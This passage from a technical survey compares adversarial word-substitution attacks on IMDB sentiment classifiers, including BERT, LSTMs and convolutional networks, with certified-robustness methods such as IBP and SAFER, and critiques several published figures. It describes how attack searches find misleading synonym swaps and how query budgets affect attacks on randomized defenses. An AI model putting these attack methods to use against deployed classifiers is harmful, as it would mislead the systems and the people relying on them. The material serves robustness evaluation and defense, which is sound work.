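| Convolutional network | 89.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 524 |
| LSTM | 89.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 666 |
| BERT | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |

The reviews average 215 words, so 3.5% of an average review is seven or eight words. The convolutional network's accuracy under attack of 0.0% is conclusive, as long as the edits count as allowed. BERT's 13.6% is harder to interpret, because a better search might also have brought it to zero.

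The same comparisons often include two other attacks, PWWS and BERT-Attack. PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, ranks words by a score. The score is the change in the classifier's confidence when an unknown-word marker replaces the word, multiplied by the drop in confidence when the most damaging synonym replaces it. BERT-Attack, from 2020, takes its candidate replacements from a language model's predictions of which words fit the context, instead of from a list of neighbors.

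### Which reviews are in the denominator?

Jin and colleagues count every test review, so a review that the classifier gets wrong before the attack lowers the score. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly, because they wanted to measure the attack separately from the classifier's ordinary mistakes. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked reviews whose label the attack managed to flip. If the attack skips the reviews that are already wrong, the two measures are related by

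$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

The LSTM that Alzantot and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 90%, so their success rate of 97% corresponds to an accuracy under attack of about 3%. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, which by the same formula is a success rate of 85.0%. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports the same rate for TextFooler against BERT on IMDB.

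The conversion matters for comparisons with certified accuracy, which counts clean errors as failures. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 reviews correctly, an attack flips 120 of them, and a proof method certifies 650. The classifier withstands the attack on 680 of the 800 reviews it labeled correctly, or 85%. Its accuracy under attack is therefore 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, three points above its certified accuracy of 65%. Without the conversion, the gap would appear to be 20 points.

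The conversion is exact only if clean accuracy and the attack's success rate are measured on the same reviews. If clean accuracy is measured on the full test set but only a small sample is attacked, the result is an estimate.

### Settings that change the score

The choice of synonyms can affect an attack's success rate more than anything else. Yoo and colleagues attacked one BERT model on Yelp reviews of local businesses, using three sources of substitute words and the same greedy search, which tries every possible swap at each step and keeps the best one. The attack succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with neighbors from a word-vector space, 63.2% with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and 93.2% with substitutes from HowNet, which describes words by their units of meaning. The three settings also used somewhat different similarity checks, so the synonym lists may not account for the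 whole difference.

Similarity thresholds have an equally large effect. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but raised the minimum similarity between swapped words to 0.9 and between texts to 0.98. They chose these thresholds with the help of human ratings and also added a grammar checker. On IMDB, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. For an unchanged model with 90.9% clean accuracy, that would raise accuracy under attack from about 14% to 78%.

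They then removed the new checks one at a time. The attack's success rate was 15.0% without the grammar checker, 45.0% without the text-similarity check, and 87.1% without the word-similarity check, so most of the apparent robustness came from rejecting loose synonyms.

Limiting the share of words an attack may change also raises accuracy under attack, by an amount that depends on the classifier. Jia and colleagues counted how many words the genetic attack changed in the reviews where it succeeded. Against their provably trained convolutional network, the attack nearly always either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. Against networks trained normally or on randomly reworded reviews, it often succeeded only after many changes. A strict limit would therefore raise the scores of these two networks but hardly affect the provably trained one, which could hide much of the benefit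 of provable training.

The sampling error in accuracy under attack is about three times as large with 100 test reviews as with 1,000. Slow attacks encourage small samples, so a stronger but slower attack can produce a noisier score. Running two attacks on the same reviews makes their scores easier to compare, because the sampling error then largely affects both in the same direction.

### A longer search finds more

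Yoo and colleagues also kept the model and the allowed edits fixed and changed only the search. These are their 2020 results for BERT on Yelp reviews with word-vector synonyms:

| Search | Success rate (%) | Average queries per review |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9 | 61 |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7 | 189 |
| Genetic | 37.6 | 5,098 |
| Greedy | 39.5 | 810 |
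| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7 | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 20,279 |

Beam search works like greedy search but keeps several of the best altered texts at each step, here eight. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that a wider beam finds better solutions but takes longer. Particle swarm optimization keeps a population of altered texts and mixes each one with the best texts found so far.

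Particle swarm found harmful edits for 47.2% of the reviews, so at least that share was vulnerable. The random-order search found them for only 29.9%. Using that search alone would have meant counting at least 17.3% of the reviews as robust when they were vulnerable to allowed edits. The results don't suggest that particle swarm found every vulnerable review, so the true share could be higher.

Which search method works best depends on the query budget. With only a few hundred queries per Yelp review, methods that rank words first do relatively well. Greedy and beam search overtake them when more queries are available, because the number of queries they need grows with the square of the text's length. For long texts, Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking words first, which is a sensible way to save time but probably misses more harmful edits.

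Attack search methods must be compared using the same allowed edits. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's, but it accepted looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's rules on short film-review texts, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under stricter rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries for this small advantage.

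### Checking an attack against every allowed edit

Comparing attacks shows that the weaker ones miss harmful edits, but it can't show how many the best one misses. Counting those requires trying every allowed edit. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) did this for single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST2) and compared the result with accuracy under an attack called HotFlip.

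They allowed combinations of three kinds of edit, each at most twice per sentence: deleting one of five common words such as "the", duplicating a word, and replacing a word with its closest synonym. They trained a separate convolutional network for each combination, with a method that uses attacks for some edits and interval bounds for others. In one version of the method, HotFlip supplies the attacks. The networks trained with that version scored as follows:

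| Allowed edits | Accuracy under HotFlip (%) | Exhaustive accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and synonyms | 73.5 | 70.2 | 3.3 |
| Duplication and synonyms | 69.7 | 57.7 | 12.0 |
| All three | 68.1 | 55.1 | 13.0 |

With all three kinds of edit allowed, HotFlip failed on 13% of the sentences even though a harmful edit existed.

Training a network against an attack can make accuracy under that attack more misleading. With all three edits allowed, the normally trained network had 54.8% accuracy under HotFlip and 42.4% exhaustive accuracy. Training on HotFlip's adversarial texts, without interval bounds, raised accuracy under HotFlip by 14.2 points, to 69.0%, but raised exhaustive accuracy by only 8.6 points, to 51.0%. Part of the gain under HotFlip came from the attack no longer finding harmful edits that still existed.

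The widest gap came from a network that read the sentences character by character, also trained on HotFlip's texts. The allowed edits were one inserted character and one replaced character, both mimicking slips to a neighboring key. The network scored 70.4% under HotFlip, but its exhaustive accuracy was 33.4%, so more than half of the sentences that survived the attack had an allowed edit that would make the network misclassify them. Another network, which sorted news articles by topic, scored 86.4% on both measures. The size of the gap depends on the network and the edits, and can't be determined from the attack score alone.

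### Why attacks miss harmful edits

HotFlip uses the slope of the classifier's loss at the current text to estimate how much each edit would raise the loss. This is fast because it doesn't require running the classifier on every edited text. But a word swap replaces a whole vector, and the slope may be a poor estimate of how the loss changes over that distance. HotFlip also keeps only a few promising texts after each edit, so it can discard an edit that would be harmful in combination with a later one. The gap is wider with duplication, probably in part because an attacker can duplicate any word but can delete only five specific words.

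Attacks that test every candidate on the classifier avoid the estimation error but can still miss combinations of swaps that flip the label. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a positive review is positive. One swap raises this to 92% and another raises it to 91%, but together they lower it to 40%. TextFooler keeps a swap only if it flips the label or lowers the confidence in the correct label, so it would reject both swaps and never try them together. An exhaustive check would find the pair.

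Zhang and colleagues calculated that a 56-word sentence has at most 68,002 versions with up to four deletions and two synonyms, few enough for a computer to check. A text of 300 characters with up to four deleted characters and one replaced character has over 20 billion versions. The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ versions under full synonym sets, far too many to check. The genetic attack of Jia and colleagues, with 60 texts, 40 generations and up to eight candidates for each change, tries roughly 20,000 of these. It chooses them far better than chance would, but leaves almost all the other versions untested.

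The gaps on SST2 therefore can't be used to correct IMDB scores. Long reviews allow many more harmful edits, which an attack may find or miss, and the genetic attack tests its candidate edits on the classifier while HotFlip relies on estimates of their effect. The SST2 results do show that an attack can fail on a large share of texts that aren't robust, even when each text allows only a few changes.

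### When the score is too low

An attack can also make a classifier look less robust than it is. Yoo and colleagues found that the original programs for the genetic and particle swarm attacks could combine two parent texts without checking whether the result obeyed the rules. They added the check to their own versions. TextFooler has a similar weakness. The similarity check in its pseudocode compares each new text with the previous altered version, so a series of small changes can pass every check and still end far from the original.

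Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 300 of those labels, but 100 of the 300 altered reviews break the rules for valid edits. The reported accuracy under attack is 50%. Only 200 of the flips are valid, so the upper bound on robust accuracy is 60%. The true value may be lower, because the attack stopped searching each of the other 100 reviews once it found an invalid edit, and a valid one may exist too.

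An edit can also follow the attack's rules and still change the sentiment. Attack programs treat the original label as correct and count any change in the classifier's prediction as an error. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable for the new text, but the attack counted this as a success. By contrast, when a stricter version of the attack changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive, which was clearly wrong.

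It can be hard to judge whether an attack has changed a review's actual sentiment. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) shows three attacks on an IMDB review that calls a film "the best oliver stone flick". One attack replaced "best" with "higher", another with "respectable" and the third with "bestest". Each also changed a few other words, and each made the classifier label the review negative. "Bestest" keeps the praise, while "respectable" weakens it, but hardly enough to make the review negative.

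If the synonym set includes a word that reverses the sentiment, the attack is still allowed to use it, and accuracy under attack remains a valid upper bound on robust accuracy as defined by that set. But it no longer measures how often the classifier makes mistakes on rewordings that keep the meaning, which is what people want to know. Edits the attack misses raise the score and edits that change the sentiment lower it, so the score may overstate or understate accuracy on those rewordings.

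## How far apart are the two numbers on IMDB when they describe the same model?

In 2019, Jia and colleagues measured both accuracies on nine networks, using the same 1,000 random IMDB test reviews and the same allowed edits for both. The genetic attack gave the upper bound on robust accuracy, and interval bound propagation (IBP) gave the lower bound.

They used a convolutional network, an LSTM and a bag-of-words network, which averages the word vectors and ignores word order. They trained each one in three ways. Standard training used only the original reviews. Data augmentation added four copies of each review, randomly reworded with the same synonym sets the attacker uses. Robust training minimized IBP's upper bound on the loss as well as the ordinary loss.

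| Training | Network | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Bag of words | 9.6 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Standard | Convolutional | 7.9 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| Standard | LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Data augmentation | Bag of words | 34.6 | 3.5 | 31.1 |
| Data augmentation | Convolutional | 35.2 | 0.3 | 34.9 |
| Data augmentation | LSTM | 33.0 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
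| Robust | Bag of words | 70.5 | 68.9 | 1.6 |
| Robust | Convolutional | 75.0 | 74.2 | 0.8 |
| Robust | LSTM | 64.7 | 63.0 | 1.7 |

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends almost entirely on how the network was trained. It is under two points for all three robustly trained networks and over thirty for all three trained with data augmentation. The network's architecture changes the gap by at most four points.

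### When the gap is narrow

The robustly trained convolutional network withstood the attack on 750 of the 1,000 reviews, and IBP certified 742 of those. The other eight are undecided, so robust accuracy on this sample lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. A stronger attack could lower the upper figure and a tighter proof could raise the lower one, but by at most 0.8 points. Sampling adds more uncertainty, because with 1,000 reviews the figure for the whole IMDB test set could easily be 2.7 points higher or lower.

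A narrow gap also shows that both methods worked well on this network. IBP certified at least 99% of the reviews on which the network was robust. The network labels about 81% of unedited reviews correctly, so the attack flipped roughly 60 reviews in the sample and missed at most eight that it could have flipped. But the attack nearly always succeeded on this network after a couple of swaps or not at all, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would work on networks that fail only after many swaps.

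The gap is also fairly narrow for the standard networks, but for a different reason. They classified so few reviews correctly under attack that the two numbers could not differ by much. On the standard convolutional network, 79 reviews survived the attack, and IBP certified only one of them. That poor result hardly matters, because the attack alone shows that the network is fragile, and even a perfect proof could not certify more than 7.9% of the reviews.

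### When the gap is wide

The augmented convolutional network classified 352 reviews correctly under attack, and IBP certified three of them. The network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. As with review 6 in the ten-review example, we can't tell from the two scores alone whether the attack missed a change that would have fooled the network or IBP failed to certify a robust prediction on each of the 349 undecided reviews.

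The proof and the attack are probably both at fault, but the table doesn't show how much of the 35-point gap comes from each. IBP is known to do badly on networks that weren't trained for it, and Jia and colleagues distrusted its bounds enough to use accuracy under attack when they compared augmentation with robust training across many settings. There is also some evidence that the attack misses harmful edits. It often had to change many words to break an augmented network, and a search is more likely to miss a harmful edit that requires many swaps at once. Augmentation also shows the network only four rewordings of a review that may have $10^{31}$.

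Jia and colleagues ran the same tests on a second task, in which a network reads two short sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An augmented network with an attention layer scored 70.8% under attack and 1.4% certified. The robustly trained version scored 73.7% under attack, about three points higher, and 72.4% certified, 71 points higher. Augmentation had raised accuracy under attack from 40.3% to 70.8%, a gain that the certified scores barely reflect.

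On IMDB, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is wide, but it doesn't change which kind of training ranks higher. The robustly trained convolutional network correctly classifies every allowed edit for at least 74.2% of the reviews, compared with at most 35.2% for the augmented one. Robust training is therefore better by at least 39 points, however loose the limits or weak the attack. The margin is at least 34 points for the bag-of-words networks and 30 for the LSTMs. Jia and colleagues also tried augmenting with up to 64 reworded copies per review, but accuracy under attack on their development set still fell well short of what robust training reached.

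### What robust training costs

Robust training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Out of 1,000 reviews, the robustly trained network would mislabel about 190 without an attack and about 60 more under attack, so most of its errors don't require an attacker.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose that attackers rework a share $p$ of all reviews with the genetic attack and leave the rest alone. The standard network then gets $89(1-p) + 7.9p$ percent right and the robust one $81(1-p) + 75p$. The two are equal at a $p$ of about 0.11. If attackers touch fewer than one review in nine, the standard network makes fewer mistakes overall. (This counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be if an attacker chooses which reviews to change.)

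The robust network's remaining failures are also milder, in that the attack mostly flipped reviews the network had originally labeled with low confidence. Jia and colleagues looked at development reviews that each convolutional network labeled correctly until the attack changed them. The robust network had originally been more than 70% confident in the correct label in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the standard network and 87% for the augmented one. This would be less impressive if robust training simply makes a network less confident about everything. A deployed system also receives only the altered review, not the original.

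The proof ran more than 2,000 times faster than the attack, but robust training made each pass through the data take two to four times as long as usual. Because the proof was so fast, Jia and colleagues compared training schedules by certified accuracy alone. That is reasonable for robustly trained networks, whose certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are nearly equal, but it would have been useless for networks trained with data augmentation.

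### The same method with other synonyms

The 74.2% belongs to one set of allowed edits. In 2020 Ye and colleagues retrained the method of Jia and colleagues as a baseline for SAFER and reported a certified accuracy of 79.74% on IMDB. The network was again convolutional, and in both studies the attacker could change every word that has a synonym. Several other things differed:

| | Jia and colleagues | Rerun by Ye and colleagues |
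|---|---|---|
| Synonyms of a word | Up to eight nearest neighbors within a distance limit | Every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Word vectors that define synonyms | Counter-fitted, to move antonyms apart | Counter-fitted, then adjusted by a second method |
| Language-model filter | Yes, when testing | None mentioned |
| Test reviews | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Length of training | Until certified accuracy on development reviews stopped improving | 60 rounds |
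| Certified accuracy (%) | 74.2 | 79.74 |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference of 5.5 points, because two random samples of these sizes would usually differ by less than 3.5 points if the underlying accuracy were the same.

The language-model filter can't explain it either. Jia and colleagues dropped a synonym if it lowered the log-probability of the surrounding text, up to six words on either side, by more than 5. Without this filter, the attacker has more words to choose from, which can't raise a given network's certified accuracy. The similarity threshold of 0.8 is a more likely cause. If it leaves many words with fewer synonyms than the eight-neighbor rule does, the boxes around the word vectors shrink and the proof succeeds more often. Differences in training may also have contributed, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

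SAFER's lead depends on the baseline. With a convolutional network, it certified 81.16% of reviews, seven points more than the figure Jia and colleagues published for their method but only 1.4 points more than Ye and colleagues got when they reran it, or about 18 reviews out of 1,250. The rerun is the right comparison because all its methods were tested against the same synonyms. Ye and colleagues also reran the IBP method of Huang and colleagues, which scored 78.74%, so the three methods are within two and a half points of each other. Ye and colleagues' phrase "clearly outperforms" is too strong for the IMDB results with this network.

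No attack was run on the retrained IBP networks, so the 79.74% has no corresponding upper bound. The 75.0% from 2019 can't serve as one because it was measured on a different network with different edits.

### An attack score for certified reviews only

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, also report a certified score and an attack score on IMDB, but the two can't be compared because of how they count the attack score. Their method, WordDP, makes random rewordings of a review and averages the classifier's scores for them, giving more weight to rewordings that barely change the scores. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which was first developed to limit how much a single record in a database can affect a published result. WordDP treats the review as the database and each word as a record.

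A parameter $\varepsilon$ controls how unequal the weights may be. WordDP certifies a review if the average score of the winning label, after an allowance for sampling error, is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times that of any other label. This ratio is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and about 20 at $\varepsilon = 1.5$. Wang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on IMDB falls toward zero as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1.5.

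Wang and colleagues attacked the reviews with PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the WordNet database. They report 97.2% accuracy for WordDP, which is the share of *certified* reviews that it still labels correctly after the attack, and the highest such share over all the settings they tried. As $\varepsilon$ rises, this share rises but the number of certified reviews falls. A setting that certified only ten reviews and labeled all ten correctly after the attack would score 100%. They compare the 97.2% with 72.2% for IBP, which they describe as conventional accuracy over all attacked reviews, so WordDP's 25-point lead comes from comparing two different measures.

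The reported accuracy of WordDP on unedited IMDB reviews is also odd. It is close to 100%, but the LSTM under WordDP labels only 88.4% of those reviews correctly. WordDP was probably tested mainly on reviews the LSTM already got right. If so, its plotted certified accuracy is also too high to compare with the 74.2% of Jia and colleagues.

### Attack scores from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers compare defenses, including IBP, on IMDB. In July 2025 Bouri and Saoud tested their slope-limiting method, growth bound matrices (GBM). In June 2026 Bouri and colleagues tested S-GBT, which also limits how fast the slopes change. Both papers use PWWS, the genetic attack and particle swarm optimization (PSO) as attacks. The table also includes ASCC, a 2021 defense that trains the network on harmful points in the region spanned by the vectors of a word and its synonyms. A BiLSTM is a pair of LSTMs that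 read the text in opposite directions.

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | PWWS (%) | Genetic (%) | PSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Standard | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional | IBP | 81.7 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| Convolutional | ASCC | 84.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| Convolutional | GBM | 90.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |
| Convolutional | S-GBT, as published | 79.4 | 80.3 | 83.0 | 92.3 |
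| Convolutional | S-GBT, share of all reviews | 79.4 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| BiLSTM | Standard | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| BiLSTM | IBP | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| BiLSTM | ASCC | 84.3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| BiLSTM | GBM | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| BiLSTM | S-GBT, as published | 88.4 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| BiLSTM | S-GBT, share of all reviews | 88.4 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.7 |

The IBP rows agree well with the 2019 results. The convolutional network scores 76.0% under the genetic attack, one point above Jia and colleagues' figure, and the other two attacks do not lower its accuracy further. One would expect this if a proof covers nearly every review that survives the genetic attack, because a different attack could then change the model's prediction on almost none of them.

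For the GBM networks the choice of attack matters more. The convolutional network's score ranges from 76.3% under PWWS to 84.3% under PSO. The attacks draw on different lists of synonyms, so each score is an upper bound on robust accuracy for a different set of edits. If an attacker may use any of the lists, robust accuracy can't exceed the lowest score. Judged by its lowest score, GBM is level with IBP on the convolutional network, at 76.3% against 75.9%, and about nine points ahead on the BiLSTM. GBM also keeps far more clean accuracy, so it would be an advance if stronger attacks confirm its robustness.

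GBM helped S4 much less. S4 is a newer kind of network that handles long sequences by updating a hidden state with fixed linear rules. Its accuracy under attack was highest when trained with GBM, but was still only 49.4% under PWWS, 52.6% under TextFooler and 42.6% under PSO, close to or below the constant classifier's 50%. But a GBM network that used word vectors from BERT scored 90.6% under TextFooler on 500 reviews, compared with 10.3% for an undefended BERT.

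### Whether S-GBT improves on GBM

The extra S-GBT rows in the table show the published scores multiplied by clean accuracy, because Bouri and colleagues attacked only reviews the network had already labeled correctly.

The rows for the other defenses are identical to those in the 2025 paper, where Bouri and Saoud attacked 1,000 random test reviews. They don't mention selecting only correctly classified reviews, and the IBP row suggests they didn't. If its 76.0% covered only those reviews, the convolutional network would withstand the genetic attack on 62% of all reviews, far below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified for a similar network with similar synonyms.

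On this reading, S-GBT doesn't improve on GBM. Bouri and colleagues report gains of 7.8 to 9.3 points for the BiLSTM, but as a share of all reviews, the S-GBT BiLSTM scores 0.7 to 2.6 points lower than the GBM one. The S-GBT convolutional network scores more than ten points lower than GBM under every attack, and also scores lower than IBP. If the older rows also left out misclassified reviews, S-GBT would do better than GBM only with the BiLSTM. The GBM convolutional network would still get 69% to 76% of all reviews right, compared with 64% to 73% for S-GBT.

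The reported numbers also have smaller inconsistencies. The stated gain for the convolutional network under PWWS is 5.7 points, but the scores differ by 4.0. In the study of training settings, the best scores under PWWS are 82.0% for the BiLSTM and 86.1% for the convolutional network, but the main results give 86.1% for the BiLSTM and 80.3% for the convolutional network. Two labels may have been swapped, but that wouldn't explain all the differences.

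### The missing lower bound

Neither comparison includes certified accuracy, although it could in principle be computed from the slope limits. Bouri and Saoud report that GBM training cut the sum of these limits from 10,475 to 4,010 for the convolutional network and from 96.5 to 45.3 for the BiLSTM. Smaller limits make a proof easier, but the sums don't show whether any review would be certified.

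The BiLSTM would be especially hard to certify this way. Bouri and colleagues compute the S-GBT limits only for the last reading step in each direction. The effect of a swap near the middle of a 200-word review passes through about a hundred steps before reaching the last one. A proof would have to follow the effect through all of them, and the limits could become very loose by the end.

The GBM convolutional network has no certified score, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 76.3%. The IBP network beside it in the table has almost the same accuracy under attack. But when Jia and colleagues ran the proof on a network trained the same way, they certified all but eight of the 750 reviews that survived the attack.

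## Why can an attack score fall below the certified score?

Ye and colleagues (2020) obtained SAFER's highest certified accuracy on IMDB with BERT as the base classifier. They certified 87.35% of their test reviews and concluded that accuracy under attack must be at least that high. In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), Li, Xu and colleagues ran the same attacks against eleven defenses. The accuracy of SAFER with BERT on IMDB was 39.5% under TextFooler, 40.0% under TextBugger and 38.5% under BERT-Attack.

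These scores don't contradict the theorem, because they and the certificate don't describe the same classifier and edits. But the 48-point difference is a reason not to read 87.35% as a forecast of what an attacker would achieve.

### The comparison with undefended BERT

Ye and colleagues compare their certified accuracy of 87.35% with the 20.1% that an undefended BERT scored under TextFooler, down from a clean accuracy of 91%. The 20.1% can be lower because the scores are for different models. The 87.35% is a lower bound on the smoothed BERT's robust accuracy, and the 20.1% is an upper bound on the undefended BERT's.

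Such a comparison can show which model is more robust only if both numbers cover the same edits. Ye and colleagues don't say whether they limited TextFooler to their own synonym sets. The published version of TextFooler accepts neighbors with a cosine similarity above 0.7, while the proof covers only those at 0.8 or more. Some successful attacks on the undefended BERT may therefore have used words the proof doesn't cover.

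Ye and colleagues report no attack on the smoothed BERT. They deduced its minimum accuracy under attack from the theorem, and this deduction is valid only when the theorem's conditions are met.

### Checking the conditions

The settings of the certificate and the benchmark differ in almost every respect:

| | Certificate of Ye and colleagues | IMDB benchmark of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the copies decide the label | Majority vote | Average of the scores |
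| Random copies per review | 5,000 | 16 |
| Word vectors behind the defender's synonyms | GloVe, counter-fitted and adjusted again | Plain GloVe |
| Word vectors behind the attacker's synonyms | The same as the defender's | Counter-fitted |
| Words the attacker may change | All | 10% |
| Test reviews | 1,250 | 1,000 |

Two of these differences can't explain why the attack score is lower. Different random samples of this size might shift the scores by a few points, but not by 48. The 10% limit weakens the attacker, which should raise accuracy under attack. The benchmark's other limits should have the same effect: at most 50 candidates per word, a minimum text similarity of 0.84, and at most 50 queries for each word in the review.

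The synonyms do break a condition, because Li and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker and the defender different lists. They wanted to test how defenses perform when the defender doesn't know which synonyms the attacker will use. They report that 69.7% of the words in the defender's lists also appear in the attacker's, and that for those words the attacker's lists contain 73% of the defender's synonyms. If every word had the same number of synonyms, about half of the defender's synonyms would also be available to the attacker.

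That overlap measures how much of the defender's list the attacker's list covers, but the proof requires the defender's list to include every replacement the attacker can use. Suppose the defender lists 10 synonyms for "good" and the attacker lists those 10 plus 40 others. The overlap is 100%, but the proof doesn't cover the other 40 words.

BERT-Attack and TextBugger would break this condition even if both sides used the same word vectors. BERT-Attack's replacements depend on the surrounding sentence, so no fixed list contains them all. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* that TextBugger can also change the characters inside a word.

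### An average is not a vote

Li and colleagues also tested a different classifier than Ye and colleagues certified. For each copy of a review, the base classifier gives each label a logit, a raw score before conversion into a probability. Li and colleagues averaged the logits over the copies and chose the label with the highest average, whereas SAFER's certificate applies to the label that the base classifier predicts for the most copies.

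The two rules can disagree. Suppose nine of 16 copies favor "positive" by 0.5 and the other seven favor "negative" by 4. "Positive" wins the vote by nine to seven, but the average favors "negative" by about 1.5. A few copies with extreme scores can outweigh a majority, and nothing in the theorem limits how extreme a logit can be. (The proof of Ye and colleagues does work for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. It could therefore be adapted to averaged probabilities, with different certificates.)

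The number of copies also matters. If an attacker has lowered the true vote for the correct label to 55%, a sample of 5,000 copies will almost never give the wrong answer. With 16 copies, the wrong label wins about a quarter of the time, and the vote is tied another 18% of the time. Averaged scores are also noisier with fewer copies. If the defense draws new copies for each query, an attack that stops at the first wrong answer has many chances to get one from sampling noise. TextFooler made about 1,700 queries per review against SAFER in the benchmark.

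Noise can also mislead an attacker about which words matter. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that hides two random words in each copy of a text. The attack succeeded on 76.6% of texts when the model used one copy and on 96.3% when it used 50. So the small number of copies may have either lowered or raised SAFER's benchmark score.

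A certificate based on 16 copies would be nearly useless. At a 1% chance of error, using 16 copies instead of 5,000 raises the safety margin in Ye and colleagues' formula from 0.046 to 0.81. Even with a unanimous vote, at an overlap of 0.99 the method could certify a review with at most nine replaceable words, compared with 64 for 5,000 copies.

### How much do the two changes explain?

Li and colleagues changed the voting rule and the synonym lists separately, but not on IMDB. They used AG News, a collection of short news articles that a classifier sorts into four topics. These are their 2021 results for SAFER with BERT under TextFooler:

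| How the copies decide | Defender's synonym lists | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Different from the attacker's | 94.3 | 31.8 |
| Average | Same as the attacker's | 93.8 | 46.6 |
| Vote | Different from the attacker's | 94.3 | 78.6 |

Sharing the lists raised accuracy under attack by 14.8 points, and voting raised it by 46.8. The combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the two, because both changes could prevent errors on many of the same articles. The full sum would raise accuracy from 31.8% to 93.4%, just below clean accuracy. The table doesn't include voting with shared lists, the combination that matters most for the theorem.

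The 46.8 points from AG News don't apply to IMDB, and their closeness to the 47.9-point gap there is a coincidence. AG News articles average 44 words, while IMDB reviews average 208. The attacker could change 30% of the words in an article but only 10% in a review, and SAFER used 100 copies per article but 16 per review. Li and colleagues also give no certified accuracy for AG News to compare with the 78.6%.

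The benefit of voting also depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues tested RanMASK, which hides random words instead of replacing them. When it hid 5% of the words, voting raised its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 21.5% to 68.6%. When it hid 90%, voting raised it only from 37.9% to 47.9%.

Moon and colleagues measured the effect of voting instead of averaging on IMDB, but for their own defense, RSMI, which adds random noise inside the network and hides influential words. Voting raised RSMI's accuracy under TextFooler from 56.4% to 77.2% with BERT, and from 73.4% to 81.9% with RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. If SAFER gained as much as RSMI did with BERT, its IMDB score would rise from 39.5% to about 60%, still far below 87.35%. Differences in the synonym lists, the number of copies and training would have to account for the rest of the gap.

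The ablations show that both changes matter and that voting matters more on AG News. They don't reproduce the certified result or show how much each cause contributes on IMDB.

### Does voting make a model more robust?

Li and colleagues doubt that the 78.6% reflects real robustness. TextFooler needs to measure small changes in the classifier's confidence. If deleting a word lowers the average confidence in the correct label from 97% to 93%, an attacker who sees the averaged scores learns that the word matters. But if every copy still votes for the correct label, an attacker who sees only the vote shares gets 100% before and after the deletion, and learns nothing. If no replacement lowers the vote share either, the attack leaves that word unchanged.

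Li and colleagues conclude that comparing voting defenses with others may be unfair, because good attacks on voting don't exist yet. They recommend averaging the scores when testing a new defense. Moon and colleagues also averaged the scores in their main tests, to avoid giving a false impression of robustness. However, they recommend voting as a practical defense against attacks that need scores.

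These positions are compatible. Showing users only the vote does make TextFooler less effective, but the harmful edits may still exist, and a different attacker might find them. One could test this by attacking the averaging version and then putting the resulting texts to a vote. Any text that also loses the vote is a valid failure of the voting classifier, even if a direct attack would have missed it. Since the two versions use the same kind of random copies and should usually agree, this transferred attack would probably lower the 78.6% considerably.

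A test by Hoang and colleagues suggests how much the attacker's query limit matters when a defense is random. Their defense, AdvFooler, adds noise to a network's intermediate values. It scored 42.4% on IMDB under TextBugger. They then had the attack repeat its queries to average out the noise. With the original query limit, the score rose to 59.5% because the attack ran out of queries. With ten times the limit, the same model scored 38.6%, 21 points lower.

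The objection to voting applies to the 78.6% from AG News but not to the 87.35% from IMDB, which is a certified score and so doesn't depend on what an attacker can see or find.

### One defense, scores from 24% to 88%

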